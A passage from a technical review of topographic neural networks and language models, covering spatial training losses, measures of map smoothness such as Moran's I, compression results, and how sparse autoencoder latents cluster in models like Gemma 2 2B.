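Results on other tests were mixed. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, *TopoLM* scored 0.71 and the control 0.76. Guessing would score 0.5, so *TopoLM*'s advantage over guessing was about a fifth smaller than the control's. On the GLUE language tests, after further training on each task, *TopoLM* scored 0.68 and the control 0.65. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss may have reduced overfitting. With only one model of each kind, differences this small could also be due to chance.

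To look for clusters, the researchers gave the models nouns and verbs from a study in which 22 sighted people had listened to them in a scanner. The control's map of noun versus verb preference had a Moran's I of 0.11, close to a random layout, while *TopoLM*'s map scored 0.48 and had visible regions for nouns and for verbs.

*TopoLM* used a second set of words for a more specific test. An earlier brain study had found different responses to nouns and verbs when the words were concrete, such as "goose" and "knit", but not when they were abstract, such as "clue" and "heal". In the model, the noun–verb map had a Moran's I of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 in the control. This is better evidence than a single cluster, because the spatial loss contains nothing about concreteness. But it does not show that the spatial loss taught the model the distinction.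 The control's units might distinguish concrete nouns from concrete verbs just as well but be scattered, which would give a low Moran's I.

*TopoLM* also had clusters that responded more to sentences than to strings of non-words. As in the human language system, the clusters had similar response profiles. In people, sentences also activate this system more than lists of unconnected words do, but the model's clusters did not show this difference. The control didn't either, so the cause probably lies in the underlying language model.

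### How blurring creates clusters

In functional MRI (fMRI), the scanning method behind most human brain maps, neighbouring points partly measure the same activity. To account for this, Rathi and colleagues blurred their models' activations before computing noun and verb preferences. They treated adjacent units as 1 millimetre apart and replaced each activation with a weighted average of those around it, whose weights fell to half at a distance of 1 millimetre.

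Such averaging makes neighbours alike even if they had nothing in common. If a row of units has independent random values, and each value is replaced with the average of itself and its two neighbours, adjacent averages share two of their three original values. Their correlation is therefore 2/3, while the correlation between the original values was zero.

For the bell-shaped blur that Rathi and colleagues used, the correlation between two blurred random values at distance $x$ is

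$$e^{-x^2/4\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur, here about 0.85 millimetres. This gives 0.71 for units side by side and 0.50 for diagonal neighbours. A completely random map should therefore have a Moran's I of about 0.60 after blurring, which is exactly what the control scored:

| Noun–verb map | Moran's I before blurring | Moran's I after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.11 | 0.60 |
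| *TopoLM* | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| *Topoformer* | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Human cortex | – | 0.96 |

Blurring reduced the difference between *TopoLM* and its control from 0.37 to 0.21. The unblurred scores better reflect how the models organize their units.

The human score of 0.96 is also a poor target. It comes from a group map, and combining many people's scans blurs them further. The map has 32,492 points on the left half of the brain, and a finer mesh tends to raise the score because adjacent points are closer together. *Topoformer* avoids some of these problems by measuring smoothness on unsmoothed scans of five individuals, although each point in those scans still covers many cells.

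*Topoformer* illustrates another weakness of Moran's I. Its noun–verb map was smoother than *TopoLM*'s, but only about 11% of its units had a statistically significant preference. No units had a significant preference between concrete and abstract words, yet the maps still scored about 0.6 before blurring. In a network with local connections, neighbours share many inputs, so even a chance difference between two lists of words will vary smoothly across the sheet. Moran's I measures only how similar neighbouring values are, so a separate test is needed to establish that the preferences are real.

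Rathi and colleagues therefore also computed the score using only islands of significant units. *TopoLM* scored 0.52 before blurring and *Topoformer* −0.51. These scores don't settle which method is better, because *Topoformer* was trained on much less text and had a single attention head per layer. The researchers also suggest that *Topoformer* did poorly because it has maps only in its attention layers. They note that these layers mainly relate words to one another, while the test items were only one or two words long.

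### Clusters that the loss guarantees

The spatial loss falls when distant units respond differently, as well as when close units respond alike. Suppose a row of six units, for example, has two that respond to faces, then two that respond to scenes, then two more that respond to faces. If units of the same kind have a correlation of 0.8 and all others have a correlation of 0, the loss is 0.51. If the last two units respond to words instead, the loss drops to 0.16 because the two ends of the row now differ, even though every unit is exactly as similar to its immediate neighbours as before.

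A network with a low spatial loss must therefore place units with similar responses near each other and apart from others. Truong and Hasson conclude that successful training requires clusters in such networks, and that these clusters are "not an interesting emergent property". In their own experiments, they used losses that compare only immediate neighbours.

At the end of training in *TopoLM*, the spatial loss was 0.108 summed over all layers, or less than 0.005 per layer on average. This means that similarity followed inverse distance almost perfectly within the sampled neighbourhoods. A preference that varies among the units should therefore form patches. A single category can still have several patches, because the loss does not compare units in distant parts of the sheet.

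The loss does not, however, determine which categories will have patches, how large the patches will be or which will be next to each other. The TDANN trained on labels had the same spatial weight as the standard one but formed no category patches. So a match with the brain on these details is more informative than the existence of a cluster.

Even when a model's map matches the brain's, much of the match may come from features the network would have learned without the spatial loss. If units for faces and units for bodies already respond alike in an ordinary network, a loss based on similarity will tend to place them near each other. A good control is to train an ordinary network and then rearrange its units by similarity. If the resulting map matches the brain equally well, the match did not require training with the spatial loss.

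### Tests beyond the clusters

Besides looking for clusters, researchers can test whether the layout predicts the effects of stimulating or suppressing a small patch of tissue. Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions*, simulated past experiments of this kind on the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area, in monkeys. They based the spread of each intervention on earlier physiological data and did not fit the model to the monkeys' behaviour. A TDANN reproduced the main qualitative finding, such as a change in how the monkeys classified faces, in all five tests, while a network with a random layout did so in one.

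This shows that a clustered layout helps predict the effects of local interventions. Suppressing a small area of a random layout affects an arbitrary mixture of units, so it is unlikely to impair one particular ability. But each test checked only the central claim of an experiment, and a layout clustered after training might also have passed.

Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, set a harder test by making predictions before the experiment. They placed a simulated grid of electrodes on a TDANN's sheet and moved it until the responses beneath it best matched those at the real electrodes in a macaque's IT cortex. The model then predicted which electrodes and images would most shift the animal's choices between two pictures.

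In the first experiment, with two monkeys, the predicted and actual shifts had a correlation of 0.53, but the stimulation did not reliably push choices in the intended direction. The second experiment had more candidate sites, and stimulation did push choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was only 0.09. One monkey could not take part in the second experiment because the signal from its implant had deteriorated. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test randomly chosen sites and images. Each experiment supports a different part of the claim, but neither shows that the model was better than chance at finding effective sites.

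Shah and Yamins (2025), in *Topographic Vision Transformers*, tested whether the method depends on the type of network. They applied the TDANN's spatial loss to the attention layers of a vision transformer, which, unlike a convolutional network, can combine information from distant parts of an image within a single layer. They also used a different label-free training task. The transformer developed both orientation maps with pinwheels and patches selective for categories, and its effective dimensionality fell in every layer. It had more pinwheels and more sharply tuned units than the TDANN, which brought it closer to the macaque, but its orientation map was slightly less smooth.

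Unlike the TDANN, the transformer lost no accuracy on ImageNet when Shah and Yamins added the spatial loss. So a network can form a map without losing accuracy. The reason for the difference is unclear, since the transformer differs from the TDANN in size, architecture and training task.

Shah and Yamins also measured wiring within a layer by weighting the distance between each pair of units by the attention between them. They found that the spatial loss strongly reduced long-range interactions, which could be a drawback if those interactions are useful for other tasks.

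The TDANN fails most clearly on a part of the brain that its designers did not set out to model. Cortinovis and colleagues analysed brain scans of 18 people who had looked at faces, bodies, hands, tools, other objects that a person can hold, and large objects that a person can't. They matched the three kinds of object for overall shape so that shape differences could not explain the results.

Animate and inanimate categories occupied separate areas on the underside of the visual cortex. On the side of the left hemisphere, the layout instead followed the categories' role in action. The area for hands overlapped with the area for tools, though hands are animate and tools are not. These areas were next to one for objects that people can hold but don't normally use to act on other things. Large objects had no significant area there.

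Cortinovis and colleagues then showed the same pictures to five TDANNs with different starting weights. All five separated body parts from objects, much as the underside of the cortex does, but none reproduced the action map. Hands and tools had an overlap score of 0.59, where 0.5 means no relation, and hands and other holdable objects scored virtually the same. Units that preferred tools responded about as strongly to the other kinds of object.

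The spatial loss probably doesn't explain the missing action dimension, because Cortinovis and colleagues also found none in two ordinary networks, including one that had learned to recognize actions in videos. A spatial loss can only arrange the features that a network learns, and these networks apparently did not learn which objects people use as extensions of their hands. The researchers suggest training networks through physical interaction with objects.

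The same dependence on features appears in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, which applies this kind of loss to a pretrained model. A version without the spatial loss matched human response profiles about as well, and the topographic version had no clear pinwheels. A fair test of how brain-like either model is has to score the features and their layout separately.

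## Training nearby units to have similar weights

Researchers can also train a map by comparing the weights of nearby units instead of their responses. This loss depends only on the network, while a loss based on responses needs a batch of inputs and varies from one batch to the next.

### Blurring the weights

Deb and colleagues call their version TopoLoss. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Arrange the layer's units on a grid.
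2. For each number that comes into the layer, make a map of the units' weights on that number. A layer with 768 inputs has 768 maps, and each map has one weight per unit.
3. Blur each map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and then enlarging it to its original size.
4. Compute the cosine between each map and its blurred version.

The training objective rewards high cosines:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \tau \cdot \underset{k}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(M_k, B_k)$$

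Here $M_k$ is the map for input $k$, $B_k$ is its blurred version, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the loss. The cosine is the dot product of the two maps divided by the product of their norms.

Take a row of six units and a blur that replaces each block of three weights with its average:

| Weights | After blurring | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓ | 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 |
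| 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −1, −1, −1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The first two rows contain the same weights in a different order but score differently, so the loss breaks the layer's permutation symmetry. The third row scores lower than the second because its border falls inside a block. A smoother blur would reduce this effect.

The last row gets a perfect score although all its units are the same. TopoLoss doesn't require distant units to differ, unlike the correlation loss in *TopoLM*, so only the task loss prevents the whole sheet from becoming uniform. The network can't lower TopoLoss by shrinking all its weights, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on their overall size.

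In a convolutional network, each grid position holds one filter, so the map arranges filters rather than image positions. The idea for the blur came from synaptic pruning, in which the developing brain removes excess connections, although TopoLoss removes none. Ranka and colleagues tested whether such maps help interpretability, using a simpler loss that sums the squared differences between adjacent units' weights.

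### From similar weights to similar responses

Suppose two units have the weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ and the same bias. For an input $x$, their values before the activation function differ by

$$|(w_i - w_j)\cdot x| \le \|w_i - w_j\|\,\|x\|$$

If two units have similar weights, their values are also close, and ReLU can't widen the gap. This holds for every input, including kinds that never occurred in training.

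The reverse is not true. The weights (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) give identical responses only while the first and third incoming numbers are equal. On the input (1, 0, 0), one unit gives 2 and the other 0. In general, the variance of the difference between the two units' values is

$$(w_i - w_j)^\top \Sigma\, (w_i - w_j)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If the inputs hardly vary along some direction, two units can have very different weights along it and still respond alike. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, describe a related case: nearby units might detect different features that tend to occur together, as wheels and headlights do, and so have correlated responses.

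Similar weights guarantee that two units respond to the same input with similar values, but not that their responses are highly correlated across inputs. For example, the weights (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the first input is constant and only the second varies, one unit's response rises whenever the other's falls, so their correlation is −1. Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice, since Lu and colleagues found that training units to have similar weights also made their activity correlated.

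### What the map costs

Deb and colleagues trained the following networks, which they call TopoNets, and compared them with ordinary ones:

| Network | Training data | Strengths of the loss ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1, 30 |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 10 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Wikipedia | 1, 5, 10, 50 |
| NanoGPT-125M | 10 billion tokens of web text | 0.5, 1, 50 |

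In the two language models, the loss was applied to the first layer of each feedforward block because earlier research suggested that these blocks store much of a model's knowledge.

Accuracy fell by 7% in a ResNet-18 with the loss on all 19 convolutional layers in its blocks. For a closer comparison with the TDANN, Deb and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 with the loss in only eight places, as in the TDANN. Its accuracy fell by 3%, compared with 6% for the TDANN. Deb and colleagues' appendix lists the TDANN's drop as 5%, which is closer to what Margalit and colleagues measured.

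The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the TopoNet learned from category labels and the TDANN did not, and the training task affects both the map and the accuracy.

At the strongest setting, the ResNet-18 was 25% less accurate than the ordinary network, and the network with lateral connections by Qian and colleagues was 41% less accurate. A ResNet-50 with $\tau = 1$ was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, so a larger network can make up for the lost accuracy.

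The language models lost less performance. On the grammar test BLiMP, the GPT-Neo models scored about as well as their control, and the NanoGPTs scored slightly below theirs. The NanoGPTs' gap did not seem to widen as training went from 1 to 10 billion tokens. Deb and colleagues report an overhead of 1–2% and expect no difficulty with larger models, but their largest language models have only about 125 million parameters.

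They also fine-tuned the NanoGPTs with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's attention weights. The topographic models improved more than the control, but they may not have ended up better, because a model that starts with a higher loss has more room to improve.

### Comparison with the brain

The ResNet-18 formed regions for faces, bodies and scenes. The maps for faces and bodies were similar (structural similarity of 0.79), but those for faces and scenes were not (−0.41). In GPT-Neo, units clustered by how far back in the text a change of words still affected them. Some clusters were sensitive over short stretches of text and others over longer ones, and another group fitted neither pattern. Recordings from the human language cortex also show differences in how much preceding text influences a response.

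Deb and colleagues emphasize that TopoNets predict brain responses better than the TDANN does. They used BrainScore, a collection of tests based on monkey recordings and human scans. The appendix adds the scores of an ordinary ResNet-18, which change the picture:

| | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.691 | 0.304 | 0.235 | 0.595 |
| TopoNet, $\tau = 10$ | 0.712 | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.572 |
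| TDANN | 0.693 | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.426 |

V2 and V4 are visual areas between V1 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The TopoNet's lead over the TDANN is largest in V2 and IT, but the ordinary network does at least as well as the TopoNet in both areas, so the lead there must come from something other than the map, probably the training on labels. The loss itself seems to help in V4, where the score rose with the strength of the loss, to 0.355 at $\tau = 50$.

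### Fewer directions

Topographic networks tend to have a low effective dimensionality. The map could be the cause, but so could lower accuracy, because a network's dimensionality usually grows as it learns. Deb and colleagues compared the two explanations across their networks:

| | Correlation of dimensionality with smoothness | Correlation of dimensionality with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image networks | −0.85 (p = 0.003) | 0.64 (p = 0.06) |
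| Language models | −0.96 (p = 0.0005) | 0.37 (p = 0.41) |

Dimensionality correlated much more strongly with smoothness than with accuracy, and the difference was statistically significant in both groups. But each correlation was calculated from about a dozen networks or fewer, and the correlation of 0.64 with accuracy in the image networks is too high to dismiss accuracy as a factor there.

There is also a mechanical reason to expect smoothness to reduce the number of directions in which a layer's values vary. Suppose a layer has 900 units in three-by-three blocks, and the nine units in each block have identical weights. The layer then computes only 100 different weighted sums, so before biases and the activation function are applied, its values can vary along at most 100 directions. The closer the loss brings the weights within each block to being identical, the fewer directions remain.

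A weak loss can raise dimensionality instead of lowering it. GPT-Neo's dimensionality was higher at $\tau = 1$ than without the loss, and fell only at $\tau = 5$ and above. Truong and Hasson found a similar rise at the weakest setting in their small image classifiers.

### Is a map easier to compress?

Deb and colleagues tested two compression methods and report that TopoNets also withstand compression better than ordinary networks. They suggest that TopoLoss could help shrink large language models.

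Pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero. Removing up to 80% of the weights from ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and GPT-Neo this way reduced performance less in the topographic versions than in the standard ones.

The second, downsampling, shrinks the sheet of weights. Dividing the sheet's height and width by √5, or about 2.2, removes 80% of a layer's weights. The method then enlarges the layer's smaller grid of outputs to the original size before adding the biases. Downsampling GPT-Neo's topographic layers this way reduced the whole model from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters, or by 19%. Models trained with a strong topographic loss kept most of their performance. The TopoNets project page reports that NanoGPTs with 20% of the weights left in these layers showed no significant drop in performance.

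The downsampling result follows almost directly from the loss. Write $D$ for shrinking a sheet and $U$ for enlarging it. The compressed layer computes

$$U\big((DW)x\big) = (UDW)\,x$$

The right-hand side is what the original layer would compute with blurred weights $UDW$ in place of $W$. TopoLoss rewards similarity between $W$ and $UDW$, using a blur factor of 3, which is stronger than the 2.2 in the test. If training succeeds, downsampling should do little damage.

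The ordinary control is also easy to beat because its units are in arbitrary order, so downsampling averages unrelated units. A stronger control would first place similar units side by side, or use a compression method that doesn't depend on a grid. Training an ordinary model with 102.3 million parameters from the start would be even more useful. If that model did as well as the compressed TopoNet, the only advantage of TopoLoss here would be the freedom to choose a model's size after training.

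Pruning is a fairer test because it ignores the units' positions. Deb and colleagues conclude that TopoNets have sparser weights, with more of them close to zero. Redundancy could also make a network resistant to pruning, because if several units compute nearly the same thing, the next layer can lose part of one unit's signal and still get it from the others. Truong and Hasson explain topographic networks' resistance to pruning this way. They also note that some compression methods create redundancy on purpose, without any grid, by grouping similar weights and making them equal.

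So far, the evidence for compressibility mostly reflects redundancy that the loss introduced. Smoothness also isn't always enough for compression. When Deb and colleagues downsampled their convolutional TopoNets, accuracy fell to zero, which they attribute to the architecture.

### Weights and responses compared

Truong and Hasson compared weight-based losses with response-based losses in the same small networks. One set of networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), and the other classified small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). In each network, the convolutional layers fed a layer of units arranged in an 11 by 11 grid, which fed ten outputs.

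The weight loss was the average distance between the incoming weights of adjacent units. The response loss was 1 minus the correlation between their responses. Truong and Hasson tried six strengths of each loss and trained ten networks per setting, plus ten controls with no spatial loss. On the photographs, accuracy was 78% for the controls, 77–78% for the networks trained with the response loss and 74–77% for those trained with the weight loss.

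In a robustness test, adding random noise to the weights between the grid and the outputs lowered accuracy on the digits by 5–10% in the weight-trained networks and by 10–20% in the response-trained ones. On the photographs, accuracy fell about twice as much in the response-trained networks as in the weight-trained ones. The weight-trained networks also did better than the controls.

Redundancy probably explains part of this advantage, because independent errors partly cancel when many units carry the same signal. Weight scale may explain another part. The weight loss falls when all incoming weights shrink, and the network can compensate with larger outgoing weights, which noise of a fixed size disturbs less. A loss based on cosines, like TopoLoss, would rule this out.

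The results for noisy images were less clear. Weight-trained networks were generally more robust than response-trained ones on the digits, but on the photographs they were more robust only at higher noise levels. In the later journal version, Truong and Hasson conclude that both losses generally helped against noise in the images, but only the weight loss consistently helped against noise in the weights. In a larger experiment, they also found improved resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network.

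The weight loss also changed how single units responded. Units were silent on fewer images than in the control or response-trained networks. Their activations before ReLU also varied more from image to image, at every loss strength for photographs but only at the two weakest for digits. The loss changed the features that units detected as well as their arrangement. In digit networks shown a rotating wedge, over 30% of weight-trained units responded most strongly to four evenly spaced angles, compared with about 20% of control units.

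The three groups differed most in their maps. Units with correlated responses were closer together in weight-trained networks than in the other two groups, and Moran's I was positive and rose with the strength of the loss. The response loss produced no smooth map. On the digits, units with a correlation above 0.3 were at best about as close together as in a control with random positions, and Moran's I was negative, which indicates an alternating pattern.

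Truong and Hasson's explanation is that a loss on immediate neighbours allows a shortcut, in which some pairs of units become almost identical and the rest stay unrelated. At the strongest setting, about 21% of all pairs had a correlation close to 1. The shortcut can't fully explain the result, because even scattered pairs should raise the average correlation between neighbours. With a weak response loss, that average was lower than in the controls, so the loss seems to have reduced the similarity it was meant to increase.

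A loss on responses, rather than weights, can also produce a map. Smooth maps appeared when the researchers switched to a response loss that compares all pairs of units, including distant ones. The TDANN and *TopoLM* also compare units well beyond immediate neighbours. A weight loss may need to compare only adjacent units because two units with the same incoming weights must respond alike to every input, which leaves fewer ways to reduce the loss without forming a smooth map.

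### A network without shared weights

Margalit and colleagues had to arrange the TDANN's units before training because units in the same convolutional channel share weights. Lu and colleagues instead gave each unit its own weights in their All-Topographic Neural Networks (All-TNNs), where each unit still receives input from a small patch of the image or the previous layer.

Each of the six layers is a sheet that follows the layout of the image. A layer with 64 channels, for example, would have an 8 by 8 square of units for each image position, all of which see the same part of the image but can detect different things. The loss is the average cosine distance between the weights of each unit and those of its neighbours below and to the right. The sheet wraps around at the edges so that its centre has no special status. A factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the loss.

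Lu and colleagues trained five networks per setting on ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. They compared All-TNNs with convolutional networks and with locally connected networks, which are All-TNNs without the loss that encourages nearby units to have similar weights. All-TNNs developed orientation maps with pinwheels in the first layer and clusters for faces, places and tools in the last layer. The locally connected networks had a salt-and-pepper layout, so the photographs and local connections were not enough to produce a map.

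First-layer units varied most at the centre of the sheet and became more alike towards the edges. When the researchers shifted all training images by 30 pixels, the varied region shifted too, so it follows the useful part of the image. With $\alpha = 10$, removing a quarter of the units reduced accuracy from 36% to 29% if the units came from uniform regions, and to 10% if they came from varied regions.

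Lu and colleagues conclude that smoothness shows which units are safe to remove, though a drop in accuracy from 36% to 29% is a loss of about a fifth. Removing units from varied regions also leaves the network unable to process the part of the image where the object usually is. That would do more damage whether or not the units there were more diverse.

To compare the networks with people, Lu and colleagues asked 30 participants to identify objects that appeared for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions. For each of 16 categories, this gave a map of how accuracy depended on position. They computed the same maps for the networks:

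| Network | Accuracy on ecoset | Match with human maps | Match in how categories differ | Energy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 43.2% | 0.096 | 0.020 | 10.4 |
| Locally connected | 36.9% | 0.235 | 0.081 | 1 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 1$ | 34.5% | 0.292 | 0.070 | 0.95 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 10$ | 36.0% | 0.306 | 0.185 | 0.64 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 100$ | 35.8% | 0.333 | 0.153 | 0.37 |
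| Highest score the human data allow | – | 0.869 | 0.667 | – |

Both matches are correlations. The first can be high just because people and networks both do best near the centre. The second is computed after removing any pattern common to all categories, and it tests whether, for example, the maps for two animals are more alike than those for an animal and a vehicle. The energy measure adds up the sizes of all activations before and after ReLU, expressed here relative to the locally connected networks. It estimates the energy biological neurons would use for this activity, not the electricity a computer would use.

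The locally connected networks separate the effect of giving up shared weights from the effect of adding a training loss for similar weights. Giving up shared weights accounts for most of the lost accuracy and more than half of the improved match with human maps. The added training loss accounts for most of the improvement in how categories differ. Lu and colleagues' 2023 preprint left these networks out of its comparison with people, so any advantage over convolutional networks could have come from either change.

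Even the best All-TNN is far below the human ceiling. The TDANNs scored only 0.085 and −0.077 on the first match, but they were trained on different photographs. The second match depended heavily on the training task. When Lu and colleagues trained All-TNNs with SimCLR, the orientation maps and category clusters still formed, but the correlation fell to −0.014. They suggest that SimCLR's heavy cropping may have removed the information about where each kind of object usually appears.

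## Clusters of features in language models

The maps described so far exist because researchers trained networks to form them or drew them afterward. Language models form clusters without such training, though of features rather than units. Researchers find these features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and SAE latents for related subjects often have similar directions. It is less clear whether this similarity reflects a division of labour inside the model or something simpler, such as which words appear together in text.

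### Comparing two latents

One measure of nearness is the cosine between two latents' directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, and the cosines between random pairs of directions in it have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so even a small cosine can be meaningful. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) examines latents that respond to informal language across several languages. In one layer, their average cosine was 0.065, compared with 0.0007 for randomly chosen latents. But a cosine of 0.065 corresponds to an angle of 86 degrees, so a "cluster" can consist of directions that are only slightly closer together than random ones.

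These are neighbourhoods of directions, so they carry no information about the numbering of units and do not correspond to patches of units.

The other common measure is co-occurrence, or how often two latents are active in the same passage. Suppose two latents have these counts over 1,000 passages:

| | Latent B active | Latent B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A active | 30 | 20 | 50 |
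| Latent A silent | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The phi coefficient summarizes the table as

$$\phi = \frac{ps - qr}{\sqrt{(p+q)(r+s)(p+r)(q+s)}}$$

where $p$ is the number of passages with both latents active, $q$ the number with only A, $r$ the number with only B and $s$ the number with neither. The sums under the root are the four totals in the table's margins. Here it is 27,500/47,500, or 0.58. This is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros.

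If the latents had the same totals but were never active together, phi would be −0.05. A simpler measure, the share of passages in which both are active or both are inactive, would hardly distinguish the two cases, at 0.96 in the first and 0.90 in the second, because most latents are inactive most of the time.

### Lobes

Researchers had noticed neighbourhoods of related latents in flat pictures of SAE dictionaries. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured the pattern across a whole dictionary, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

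1. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, with up to 1,024 tokens from each, and divided them into blocks of 256 tokens.
2. They counted how often each pair of latents was active in the same block, ignoring activations of 1 or less.
3. They computed the phi coefficient for each pair.
4. They applied spectral clustering, which treats the scores as strengths of connection and divides the latents into a chosen number of groups with weak connections between them.

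Li and colleagues grouped the features without using their directions and called the groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain. When they divided the features into two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English, and the two were roughly equal in size. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

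Li and colleagues then tested whether the lobes also occupied different parts of activation space. They clustered the latents again by cosine similarity, and the agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. On latents it had not seen, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions. Of the five measures of co-occurrence they tried, the phi coefficient matched the directions best, but all five found the code and mathematics lobe.

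These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 data points, a correlation of only 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations above zero. The null hypothesis, that directions are unrelated to co-occurrence, is also easy to reject.

At a smaller scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "Austria" to "Vienna", for example, would match the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". Among SAE latents they found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, the pattern became much clearer once they removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as one that tracked word length. Their method favours directions that make known groups compact, so part of the improvement comes from the method itself.

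At the largest scale, Li and colleagues found that the dictionary's directions vary much more along some axes than others. The variance falls off roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in layers 0 and 24. They write that they have not explained why any of this structure forms.

### Words that appear together

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition, in which features overlap because there are more of them than units, does not by itself explain where features lie relative to one another. Correlations in the data could explain part of this arrangement. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) kept correlated features at right angles when they had enough dimensions, and otherwise placed them as close together as possible.

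In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency with real text. They gave a small autoencoder a list of 10,000 common words, marked to show which ones appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The network had to compress the list into a few hundred numbers and then reconstruct it. It wasn't given word order or a language task, but it still had to assign each word a direction.

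With 200 numbers, the directions formed visible clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. With 800 numbers, the clusters weakened, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training rule that penalizes large weights.

Overlap between directions usually causes errors, because one word's presence changes the readout for another. If the two words tend to appear together, this interference helps. For example, "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages that mention "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with the surrounding words than from the word alone.

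So clusters by subject can form in a network that only compresses word lists. They are a real property of the network, but they don't require specialized regions. Gemma is far more complex than this autoencoder, so the experiment identifies a sufficient cause of clustering, which may not be the main one in Gemma. That cause does fit the lobes well, since latents for brackets, indentation and variable names will be active in the same blocks because the collection contains files of code.

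### What the autoencoder adds

Some of the similarity may come from the SAE instead of the language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from orthogonal features, so any similarity between latents had to come from the SAE. One test used five features, two of them active on average, and one feature tended to be active with each of the other four. An SAE that could use two latents per input recovered all five features, but an SAE limited to an average of 1.8 mixed some of that one feature into the latents for the other four.

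Training rewards this mixing because it can lower reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of which were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE to five latents. Its mixed directions gave a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions.

Even slight mixing can create a neighbourhood. Suppose two latents follow features $f_1$ and $f_2$, but each also picks up 0.3 of a third feature, $f_0$, and all three features are at right angles with length 1. The cosine between the two latents is then

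$$\frac{(f_1 + 0.3f_0)\cdot(f_2 + 0.3f_0)}{1 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.09}{1.09} \approx 0.08$$

which is more than the average for the informal-language latents. Each also has a cosine of 0.29 with a latent that follows $f_0$ alone.

For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents were least similar to one another when about 200 to 300 were active per token. The SAE that Li and colleagues used for the same layer has an average of 41 active per token. The number that minimizes similarity may depend on the dictionary's size and training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that mixing contributes to the lobes. Repeating the lobe analysis on SAEs with different numbers of active latents would show how much mixing contributes.

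A dictionary that is too small has a similar effect. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features, and that narrower SAEs do this more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared 22 latents for words that begin with certain letters, such as "a" or "ac". Their median cosine was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one of 131,072. The larger SAE could also use twice as many latents at once, so either change could be responsible, but in both cases how close the latents are depends on the SAE.

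*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives mathematical conditions that link the angle between two latents to when they are active. For example, if at least one of two latents is always active, their directions can't stay closely aligned, because merging them would lower the loss. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, an older language model, all 14 million pairs Dorrell checked met the pairwise condition on text like the SAE's training data, but some pairs violated it on code and on French. The conditions allow rare, independent features to lie at any angle, so they constrain the geometry without forcing related latents to cluster.

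### One feature, several latents

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) recounts how a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split in a larger SAE into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

Splitting could produce the agreement that Li and colleagues measured. The three base64 latents probably have similar directions because they divide up what was one feature. They would also be active in the same 256-token block, though mostly on different tokens. They would then count as neighbours by both measures, even if the language model has only one base64 feature.

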